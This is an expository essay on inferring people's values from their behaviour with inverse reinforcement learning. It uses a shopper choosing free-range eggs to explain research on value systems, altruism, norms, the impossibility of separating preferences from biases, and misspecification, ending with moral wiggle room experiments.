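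Most of this confidence comes from the set-up rather than from the two egg purchases. Suppose the assistant also allowed for a weight of 2, at which Mara would be indifferent and would buy cheap eggs half the time. If all three weights were equally likely at first, the same two purchases would put "does not care" at about 75 percent and the weight of 2 at 24 percent. The choice of β matters even more. With the original two weights and a β of 0.1, which describes a very careless shopper, two cheap cartons would raise "does not care" only from 50 to 60 percent.

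The calculation also treats the two purchases as separate decisions. If Mara simply reached for the same carton as last week, the second purchase adds little evidence about her values, and the assistant has counted one decision twice. The assistant's list also omits the possibility that Mara cares but cannot spare the 2 units, which is one of many ways different values can lead to the same conduct.

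IRL usually assumes that the person chooses nearly as well as possible. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop this assumption and study a person who starts out choosing badly and improves. In one version, the person's average shortfall against the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero. In another, the person's choices gradually settle into the noisily rational pattern. The researchers prove guarantees for several methods of inferring such a person's rewards and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. For example, someone who has just started to buy their own food is still learning to choose well, so an assistant should not infer much from the first few weeks of receipts.

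### Several values at once

Mara's outlook so far comes down to one number. Most moral choices involve several values, and an assistant has to learn what each of them means in practice as well as how much it counts. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as separate jobs. They start from a list of named values and learn a reward function for each, which scores how far an action promotes that value. They assume that everyone in a society roughly shares these scores. What differs from person to person is the value system, the relative weights on the values, and a person's overall reward is the weighted sum:

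*R* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*m*</sub>*R*<sub>*m*</sub>

They illustrate this with a driver choosing between two routes. The short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because of traffic jams. The motorway takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel, and scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city route and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway, so takes the motorway. An observer who assumed that people simply follow their most important value would wrongly conclude from this trip that the driver cares more about sustainability.

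The method learns what a value means from comparisons. Experts look at two courses of action and state how much better one serves a single value, and a neural network learns scores that fit their answers. Watching behaviour would not be enough, because someone who always picks option *a* over *b* and *c* never shows which of *b* and *c* they consider worse. If the comparisons link all the examples in a chain and the network fits them perfectly, their learned scores provably differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

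The method uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer an individual's weights. The algorithm starts with a guessed set of weights, computes how someone with those weights would act, and compares how often that hypothetical person and the real one take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the process.

The team tested the method on simulated people. In one test, firefighters in a burning high-rise act on two values. Professionalism means following good practice, such as not tackling the fire without proper equipment, and proximity means saving lives at almost any cost. The simulation has 1,200 possible situations and seven actions. The researchers created firefighters with six different weightings, from all proximity to all professionalism, and the algorithm recovered every weight to within about 0.002. For example, it estimated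 weights of 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601. The learned value systems also ranked more than 99 percent of randomly chosen pairs of action sequences correctly.

The other test used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, and the learned value systems ranked at least 95 percent of random pairs correctly, but some of the weights were badly wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, while the algorithm inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. This happened because fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver worried about the climate often take the same road.

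This error is harmless as long as the assistant only picks routes in Shanghai. It would matter if the driver asked for help buying a car, where speed and low fuel use no longer go together. An assistant that serves someone's moral convictions will often be in that position, because it must apply what it learned in one setting to another.

These are good results, but the method was tested under ideal conditions. The simulated people maximized a weighted sum of exactly the values on the list, and their other needs and goals could only break ties. The researchers also gave the algorithm the exact frequencies with which each simulated person would take each action, so it didn't have to work from a limited sample of their behaviour. The firefighter test used 10,000 comparison pairs for each value, far more than most experts would sit through, and the researchers suggest simple rating scales as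 an easier substitute.

The assumption that people mean the same thing by a value seems especially doubtful in morality. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues themselves note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the work. Mara may think that animal welfare means room to roam, while a vet thinks first of disease. If the assistant uses the vet's scores to interpret Mara's purchases, it will misjudge how much she cares about animal welfare.

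*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole societies. Members compare pairs of action sequences, both overall and by each value. The algorithm sorts the members into clusters with similar weights, re-estimates each cluster's weights, and repeats both steps. Meanwhile, it learns a policy for each cluster. The comparisons include behaviour these policies produce, so the answers cover situations that are likely to come up.

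In a society of 15 simulated firefighters, the model for a member's cluster correctly predicted that member's comparisons 96.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 92.2 percent for an existing method. With 28 simulated car drivers who weighed reaching their destination against pedestrian safety and comfort, the figures were 90.8 and 89.0 percent. Clustering lets an assistant make a decent first guess about someone it has little data on, but the drivers had 14 different value systems and the algorithm used only four to six clusters, so some drivers with different values got the same model.

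### Learning generosity from a cooking game

All the people in those tests were simulated. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied IRL to real people to study altruism in two cultural groups. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in neighbouring kitchens have 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as they can. Each soup takes three onions and earns its cook 10 points. The onions are close to the stove in one kitchen and much further away in the other.

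The participants began in the easy kitchen. They didn't know that the other cook was a computer program. It called for help whenever it passed the counter between the kitchens empty-handed. A participant could put an onion on that counter for the other cook, but this left less time to make their own soup. In this round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14.

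The researchers then used IRL to learn one reward function from the Latino participants' play and another from the White participants'. For comparison, they learned two more from examples of a cook who shares every onion and a cook who shares none. They measured each reward function's altruism by dividing its average reward for the steps of sharing an onion by its average reward for the steps of cooking with it. According to *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, a summary from I-LABS, the University of Washington institute where some of the researchers work, each group's AI learned that group's degree of altruism and could apply it in a scenario outside its training.

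The study shows that IRL can learn a morally relevant tendency from ordinary people's play without being told how much sharing is worth. But it recovers a group's average behaviour, not any individual's values. The standard deviations were 0.28 onions per soup among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, so people within each group typically differed by much more than the 0.10 between the group averages. An assistant that estimated Mara's generosity from her ethnic group would learn very little about her, and she would have good reason to resent it.

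It is also unclear how stable the measured value is. In a middle round, participants worked in the awkward kitchen, half with a program that gave them onions and half with one that never did. Back in the easy kitchen, those who had received help shared significantly more than before, and the others did not. The difference between the two cultural groups was statistically significant only in the opening round. If a minute with a helpful partner can change someone's conduct that much, an assistant that saw only one round would have limited evidence of that person's altruism.

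A player may also hand over an onion for reasons other than kindness, such as not caring about points or wanting the other cook to stop asking for one. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate such motives with a model in which each agent weighs its own welfare against that of others. They find that placing an agent in different groups lets them reliably identify both what it wants for itself and how altruistic it is. Similarly, a man who cooks elaborate dinners for his friends may love cooking or love his friends, and knowing what he eats when he is alone helps to tell which.

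Once a person's tastes are separated from the weight they put on other people, the method can also generate behaviour at any chosen level of altruism, even when the demonstrations cover only a narrow range. This could help with ethically informed preferences. If Mara says she ought to be more generous than she is, an assistant could keep her tastes as they are and raise only the weight on other people.

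### Norms and the memory they need

All of these methods express a person's values as a reward function. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object that reward functions represent norms badly. Standard IRL makes the Markov assumption, under which the reward for an action depends on the present situation and not on how the person got there. But many norms depend on what happened earlier. If Mara promised her sister to buy free-range eggs until Easter, the promise alone makes it wrong to buy the cheap ones, since the cartons and prices on the shelf haven't changed.

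They prove the point with an example that has three situations, which could be a night nurse's two wards and the corridor between them. She must always enter the ward she has not just left, so in the corridor she needs to remember where she came from. A reward function based only on her current location cannot distinguish the two cases, so an assistant that maximizes it will break the rule half the time. This is true of every such reward function, so more data would not help.

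A year later, in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) simulated a care robot that should give care if and only if the patient's latest signal was a yes. At each step, the patient had a 10 percent chance of giving consent and a 10 percent chance of withdrawing it, so the robot had to remember the last signal. But the description of the situation that IRL received included a signal only at the step when the patient gave it. In each of 500 trials, IRL learned a reward function from 30 demonstrations of correct conduct, each 30 steps long, and the robot then acted on that function. In every trial, the robot either gave care without consent or withheld care the patient wanted in 30 to 70 percent of steps.

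Kasenberg and colleagues prefer norm inference, which searches for an explicit rule instead of a reward function. They write rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". Their algorithm looks for short rules that the demonstrator breaks much less than someone acting at random would. The comparison with random behaviour excludes empty rules, which nearly any conduct would satisfy. A person can read and correct the resulting rules much more easily than a table of rewards.

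They also tested norm inference on behavior that followed no rule. In 50 trials, an agent moved around a grid of 16 squares with randomly chosen rewards, and they tried to explain its movements as obedience to a rule. In many cases, an apprentice that followed the inferred rule earned nearly as much reward as the original agent.

If the robot's description of the situation includes the latest signal, the consent rule satisfies the Markov assumption and poses no special difficulty for IRL. Kasenberg and colleagues object that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and that knowing this is practically the same as knowing the norm. They argue that recording the whole past would not work either, because no situation would ever occur twice and the system would have nothing to generalize from. They accept that a system could learn what to remember while it learns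 the rewards, perhaps using a neural network with a memory, though people would find it harder to inspect.

That concession greatly weakens the objection, which still counts against reward functions with a thin description of the situation, but not against those that take in a learned summary of the past. The experiment is also a weaker comparison of the two methods than it looks, because IRL failed on the consent rule but the researchers report no run in which norm inference found it. They write that norm inference could find the rule "in principle" but that the search would take a long time in practice.

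Norms and weights also respond differently to price, and extra memory does not remove this difference. With a welfare weight of 4, Mara's assistant buys the better eggs when they cost 2 units more and the cheap ones when the gap grows to 5. If she has a rule against eggs from caged hens, the gap makes no difference. Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid for such cases, in which the assistant keeps to the norms as far as it can and maximizes reward only among the remaining actions. It would rule out eggs from caged hens and then look for the cheapest of the rest. Whether this suits Mara depends on whether she would give up her rule if the price were high enough, and the assistant can get some idea of that by watching what she does as prices rise.

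### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

Arnold and colleagues also complain that a system trained by IRL "might know what to do, but not why to do it". In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx develops a version of this complaint that does not depend on norms. He gives the example of Miriam, who values her flu vaccination only because she doesn't want the flu. A list of numbers can record that she prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, and being healthy to having the flu, but not that she wants the vaccination because she wants to stay healthy. An IRL system that observed her at the clinic might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would have no way to infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

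This matters because people have many preferences that their choices never reveal. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would rather not have one there. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, since a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. Statistical prediction of the kind Spotify uses to recommend music works well when many people have faced similar choices. It helps little with a new technology or an unprecedented disaster, because nobody has faced those choices yet.

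His remedy is to infer values from other values. In his formula, the value of an outcome *o* is its value for its own sake, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The impact of *o* on an outcome *x* is the expected value of *x* happening or not happening if *o* occurs, minus the same expected value if *o* does not occur. Both expected values use the probabilities the person believes.

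Mara's weight of 4 could arise even if she doesn't care about the free-range label itself. Suppose she assigns a value of −10 to the suffering of the hens that laid her eggs and 0 to its absence. She believes these hens suffer with probability 0.9 if she buys the cheap eggs and 0.5 if she buys free-range. The expected value is then −9 for the cheap carton and −5 for the free-range one, so choosing free-range is worth 4 units to her.

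Now she learns that most free-range hens live in crowded sheds, and she raises the 0.5 to 0.8. The free-range carton is now worth only −8 − (−9) = 1 unit more to her than the cheap one, which is less than the extra 2 units it costs. An assistant that had stored "free-range: 4" would keep buying it. If the assistant had stored her concern for the hens instead, it would stop, and it could also predict her view of the eggs in mayonnaise and cake, which she has never mentioned.

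Defenders of reward functions can answer that reinforcement learning can already represent this. It distinguishes the reward of a state from the value of an action, which takes into account everything the action is likely to lead to. If the assistant has a model of what Mara believes about farms, it can attach the reward to the hens' suffering and use the model to calculate the value of the carton. De Font-Reaulx agrees that the basic tools exist, so his objection applies more to how researchers have used reward functions than to the format itself. He says they tend to treat a person's reward function as just a ranking of outcomes, and he knows of no IRL method that builds in the links between values.

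He may also overestimate how much the assistant can infer from the links. Chains of reasons have to end in things a person values for their own sake, and the assistant must still learn those some other way. If Mara thinks breaking a promise is wrong whatever the consequences, her concern for hens will not help the assistant predict that. The formula also needs her beliefs, which are no easier to observe than her values. An assistant that sees her pay extra for free-range eggs still has to find out what she thinks the label means.

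## Why behaviour alone does not identify values

Mara's receipts leave several questions open, including what she thinks the label means. Very different reward functions can make the same behaviour best, and people who share a reward function act differently if their beliefs differ. People also often fail to do what would serve their aims, so an assistant that infers aims from behaviour has to know how people go wrong. Further observation can resolve much of the ambiguity between reward functions and some of the uncertainty about beliefs, but there is a proof that observation alone is not enough to identify how people are irrational.

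### Many reward functions, one shopping basket

Ng and Russell knew from the start that inverse reinforcement learning gives ambiguous answers. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they worked out the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the function that assigns a reward of zero to everything, because every policy is equally good under that function.

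Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If an assistant doubles every reward or adds the same constant to each, its ranking of policies stays the same. A less obvious change, called potential shaping, also preserves the ranking. Take any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and change the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

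Here *a* is the action, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the person multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose Φ is 5 in the egg aisle and 0 everywhere else. Mara then gets 5γ for entering the aisle and loses 5 when she leaves one step later. Discounted, that loss is also 5γ, so the two cancel, whatever she buys. An assistant that inferred *R*′ would wrongly think that Mara enjoys the egg aisle, but it would shop for her just as well.

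Other ambiguities do matter. Suppose Mara never made mistakes and bought the better eggs every week at 2 units extra. Her weight on the hens could be 3 or 300, and the assistant could not tell whether she would pay 10 units extra. It would learn more if the price changed. Mistakes would also help, because a shopper with a weight of 3 makes them more often than one with a weight of 300. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that when choices are noisy in this way, observing someone act on the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

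A person who is still learning can also reveal more about their preferences than one with settled habits. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a choice between two actions, one of which usually brings an apple and the other a banana. If each action is in fact equally likely to bring either fruit, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. But a newcomer who tries the first action, gets a banana and tries the same action again probably likes bananas. Similarly, Mara's second purchase of an unfamiliar brand may show more about her preferences than a year of buying her usual carton.

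### What Mara believes about the cartons

With weights of 0 and 4 and a premium of 2 units, the assistant became 98 percent sure that Mara did not care about hens after she bought two cheap cartons. That calculation assumed she knew how the hens lived. Suppose she thinks the hens behind both cartons are equally well kept. She then sees no benefit in paying the extra 2 units, so the more expensive eggs are worth −2 to her whether her weight is 0 or 4. With either weight, she buys the cheap carton with probability 0.88. After two purchases, both weights have a score of 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.88, so each still has a probability of 50 percent, as it would after two hundred purchases.

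The assistant usually will not know what she believes. It can allow for this by assigning some probability to her being misled. For simplicity, this probability is the same at either weight and stays fixed from week to week.

| Chance that Mara thinks the hens live equally well | "Does not care" after two cheap cartons | Highest it can go, however many she buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 100% |
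| 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 66% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Even a modest doubt about Mara's beliefs limits what the assistant can learn from her purchases. Each cheap carton she buys is evidence against her both caring and knowing the facts. But the assistant can't tell from her purchases whether she is indifferent or cares and is misled, because she would buy the same cartons either way. To tell these apart, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as what she buys after it has told her about the cages.

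Steinhardt and Evans give similar examples on the AI Alignment Forum. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk. Someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and the observer infers that they like resetting them. An observer can also misjudge a person's values by being wrong about their options. If the free-range eggs had sold out and the assistant did not know, it would treat Mara's purchase of the cheap carton as a choice against the hens' welfare.

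Economists interpret the noise in these models differently. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they and AI researchers arrived at the same exponential formula for choice, but in the economists' models people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all their reasons. If Mara buys free-range eggs one week in ten, she may have picked up the wrong carton, or she may have had a guest who cares about hen welfare. Both explanations fit the same frequencies. An assistant should ignore a slip but learn from a reason, and it cannot tell from the formula which one it has seen.

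### Any reward function fits, given the right planner

The possibility of mistakes raises a more general problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) study in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever in the person turns aims into actions, including errors and biases. Mathematically, it maps a reward function to a policy, so the assistant observes the policy π = *p*(*R*).

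They make the assistant's job as easy as possible by assuming that it knows π perfectly, so it can predict what Mara would do in every situation. It only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Since *R* could be anything, Mara's conduct rules out no reward function until the assistant assumes something about her planner.

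A planner that ignores its input may look like a cheat, but other absurd explanations fit her conduct equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and always returns her actual policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
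| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. For a planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Reversing both the planner and the reward function then gives the same behaviour, because −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

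A man takes soup to a sick neighbour every evening. The natural explanation is that he wishes her well and is reasonably good at helping. Another explanation is that he wishes her harm but is so bad at causing it that every attempt helps her. Both explanations predict that he will bring the soup and that he will call a doctor if she gets worse. They differ only in what a helpful assistant should do for him, because an assistant that accepted the second and pursued his supposed aim competently would harm the neighbour, for example by poisoning the soup.

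Armstrong and Mindermann also calculate how badly this could turn out, adapting an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy under a given reward function. Suppose that under some reward function *R* the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −10, and that no other reward function has a wider gap. The worst possible regret is then 20. If the assistant's policy earns 4 under *R*, its regret is 6. Under −*R* every score changes sign, so the best policy still earns 10 but the assistant's earns −4, for a regret of 14. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Since Mara's conduct is compatible with both *R* and −*R*, the assistant cannot use what it has observed to guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible.

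This is a bound on the worst case, which may still be unlikely. An assistant that gave the malicious reading of the soup a probability of one in a million could safely ignore that reading. But the assistant could not have got that figure by watching the man, because both readings predict everything he does.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

When several theories fit the same data, scientists commonly prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the absurd explanations of behaviour tend to be the simplest.

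They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits Mara can be turned into a program for her policy by adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three absurd explanations come very close to this minimum, because each is the program for her policy plus a line or two, such as "give 1 if this is what she would do, otherwise 0".

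A realistic explanation must also specify how far Mara falls short of her own aims in each situation, and human biases vary in odd ways. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would include such facts, along with judgments about which of them are errors. These judgments differ between cultures and individuals, so a program cannot find them in the policy alone.

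This last part of the argument is informal, and Mindermann and Armstrong label it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. But the mirror-image problem does not depend on the conjecture, because reversing the signs of a planner and a reward function takes only a few extra characters in any ordinary language. Even if the realistic explanation of the soup were the shortest, the malicious one would be only slightly longer.

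### How people manage to read one another

People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and they agree far more often than they would by chance. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement is consistent with their theorem. Because the theorem also applies to human observers, they conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone.

A normative assumption states what counts as a person's aim or as a mistake, which lets an observer choose between two explanations that predict the same conduct. For example, a spelling bee contestant is asked to spell "normative". He says "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. Any viewer can see that he wanted to spell the word correctly. Under the theorem, however, the blush is only more behaviour, and a suitable planner could produce it in someone who wanted to lose. The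 viewer rules out that explanation by assuming that shame and regret are signs of having missed one's aim.

That assumption makes Mara's annoyance after buying the cheap carton evidence that she cares about the hens. Otherwise, her annoyance is one more thing for a planner to explain, and so is any answer she gives if the assistant asks her. With the assumption in place, simplicity becomes useful again, because supposing that shame means much the same thing each time is simpler than supposing it means something new on every occasion. Designers must still take care over what they build in, because an assistant told to minimise shame could succeed by making people shameless, and regret can be mistaken, as Huckleberry Finn's was.

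Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Their "ought" refers only to what the person wants, not to whether anyone should act on it.

Better prediction does not remove the need for such assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations. Yet because they know about addiction, most people would still say that he smokes because he is addicted, and that an assistant should not keep offering him cigarettes.

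One attempt to avoid choosing normative assumptions is to treat apparent mistakes as sensible ways to save mental effort. If thinking takes effort, a bias may be the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. This could narrow the range of plausible planners. But as Mindermann and Armstrong point out, it assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which is false, since a couple who use contraception, for example, have not made a planning error.

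People also agree less than the soup and spelling bee examples suggest. Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which what people said they valued changed with the order of the questions. Shared assumptions are enough to tell kindness from malice, but they may not be enough to tell whether a woman who works every weekend is devoted to her patients or afraid to go home.

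### Modelling the biases

Many researchers respond to the problem by building known human weaknesses into the planner. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman simulated people walking through a small town to a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or a doughnut shop. Some are inconsistent over time, setting out for the café but giving in if their route takes them past the doughnuts. A naive walker does not foresee this, while a sophisticated one does and may take a longer route to avoid temptation. Other walkers do not know which places are open. Their algorithm infers both a walker's tastes and what type of planner the walker is.

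The detour is informative because a person takes it to counter their own weakness. If Mara started ordering eggs online to avoid seeing the cheap ones on the shelf, this would show that she wanted her concern for the hens to guide her choice. An assistant that modelled only noisy rationality would register the change of shop but not the reason for it.

Steinhardt and Evans show how much such a model can change the conclusion. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does the work, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the algorithm can account for the whole sequence only if Alice acts largely at random. A second algorithm allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people strongly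 prefer today to tomorrow but hardly distinguish one later day from the next, so they always plan to start tomorrow. This algorithm never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. An assistant with the same model would be slower to conclude that Mara did not care if she meant to change eggs next week.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the walkers' tastes can be inferred, but they attribute this to the short list of six planners, none of them perverse. Even with this list, some results take the form "either this person chooses very randomly or they are naive", which links tastes to the planner without determining either. The model also treats the trip to the café as the aim and the doughnut as the lapse. This normative assumption is reasonable, though a person who values spontaneity might disagree.

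Designers cannot list every human weakness, so other researchers try to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) either start by assuming noisy rationality and let a neural network adjust the planner to fit a systematically irrational person, or train the planner on tasks where the reward function is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between behaviour and reward from data, and is meant to handle arbitrarily poor behaviour. These methods still need a normative assumption, either that the person is close to noisily rational or that someone has correctly stated what people wanted in the training examples. Stating what people wanted is easy for chess, but for egg purchases the designers would need to find shoppers whose true concern for hens they already knew.

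### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct values. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which kinds of error the standard models tolerate. An assistant that assumes people choose perfectly has no margin for error. Assuming noisy rationality is safer. If the assistant only needs to find the person's best policy, it is enough that the person takes the best actions most often and the others occasionally. If it needs the correct ranking of all policies, it can be wrong only about β, the reliability of the person's choices.

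An error about β mostly rescales the rewards, but it can do harm when the situation changes. Suppose Mara's weight is 4 and her β is 0.5, but the assistant assumes a β of 1. At a premium of 2, she buys the better eggs about 73 percent of the time, so the assistant infers a weight of 3. It will still choose the better eggs at that price, but if the premium rises to 3.5, it will switch to the cheap ones against her wishes. If it had watched her at several prices and also estimated how much she minds spending money, it would have underestimated both numbers by the same factor and made the right choice.

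None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, which researchers often pick somewhat arbitrarily. In the egg aisle example, suppose Φ is 1,000 instead of 5 and the assistant assumes a γ of 0.90. It calculates that Mara gains 900 on entering and loses 900 on leaving, so it cannot rule out this reward function from her behaviour. If her real γ is 0.91, the loss is worth 910. This net loss of 10 outweighs anything she could buy, so a shopper with that reward function would stay out of the aisle.

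In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that small errors about discounting would usually lead to similar behaviour, but they left the question open. They returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a measure of distance between reward functions that is zero when two functions rank all policies alike. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

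These results show only what can happen. An assistant that started out expecting modest rewards would never settle on a bonus of 1,000 for standing near eggs, and Skalse and Abate note that some of their negative results may fail when the range of possible reward functions is narrow. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite somewhat encouraging experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

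The type of mistake an algorithm makes about people's behaviour seems to matter more than its size. Giles and Chan simulated people finding their way around a small grid, with 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess would be right 4 percent of the time. When the algorithm treated people who were still learning as if their habits were settled, it assigned the true reward function a probability barely above 4 percent after 181 runs. When it treated them as learning but got the details of how they learned wrong, that probability was often 20 percent or more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an assistant can infer when the only assumption is that a learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero. The assistant can find the learner's best action by copying their latest choice, but no method can reliably find how much better that action is, which an assistant needs in order to weigh hens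 against rent.

Recent work has not removed the difficulty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the model of choice is wrong, the inferred reward function is still well defined but may not be the person's own. Nothing in the result tells the assistant which is the case. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. If a person acts as a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward function would, the error stays within a limit that depends on that difference. This covers someone who is a little confused about the task, but not Mara if she gives the hens a weight of 4 and, against her own judgment, buys the cheap eggs 88 percent of the time. The reward function that fits her conduct gives the hens a weight of 0, so it differs from her own by more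 than the slight amount the result assumes.

Inverse reinforcement learning can still work very well where people clearly do roughly what they want, as when they choose driving routes. Drivers make mistakes, but few spend years on a route they think they should give up. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes what may be the largest published application, in which researchers at Google learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

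## When conduct and moral judgment diverge

When people make moral choices, they also want to look decent to others and to themselves, whereas few drivers care what others think of their route. In experiments, small changes in the setting can make generous behaviour disappear, and people's answers to moral questions often differ from what they do when someone could really get hurt.

### Choosing not to know

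Economists measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide money and the other has to accept. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Kuang, Dana and Weber had dictators choose between two splits. One gave the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and the other gave each player $5. Of 19 dictators, 74 percent gave up a dollar to choose the even split. An observer would infer that most people give real weight to how much money someone else gets. If a dollar for the other player is worth *w* dollars to the dictator, the even split is worth 5 + 5*w* and the uneven one 6 + *w*, so anyone with a *w* above 1/4 prefers the even split.

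Another 32 dictators also chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they didn't know what the other player would get. The other player's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that the $6 option gave the other player $5 and the $5 option gave them $1. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44 percent did not. Among the dictators who actually faced the original payoffs, only 38 percent chose the even split.

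No fixed set of weights explains both results. A dictator who hasn't clicked expects the other player to get $3 on average either way, so taking the $6 makes sense. But anyone with a *w* above 1/4 should click first, because half the time they would discover they prefer the other option. If 74 percent of people have such a weight, at least 74 percent should click, but only 56 percent did. The groups were small, so chance could explain some of the difference.

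Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version, in which two dictators decided for one recipient. The recipient got $1 only if both chose selfishly, so either could guarantee a fair result. Dictators were much more likely to choose selfishly than when they decided alone. A dictator's choice affects the outcome only if the other dictator is selfish, and then the trade-off is the same as in the original game, except that each can share the blame.

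Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding on ignorance with a double-blind design meant to exclude other explanations. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent of people avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

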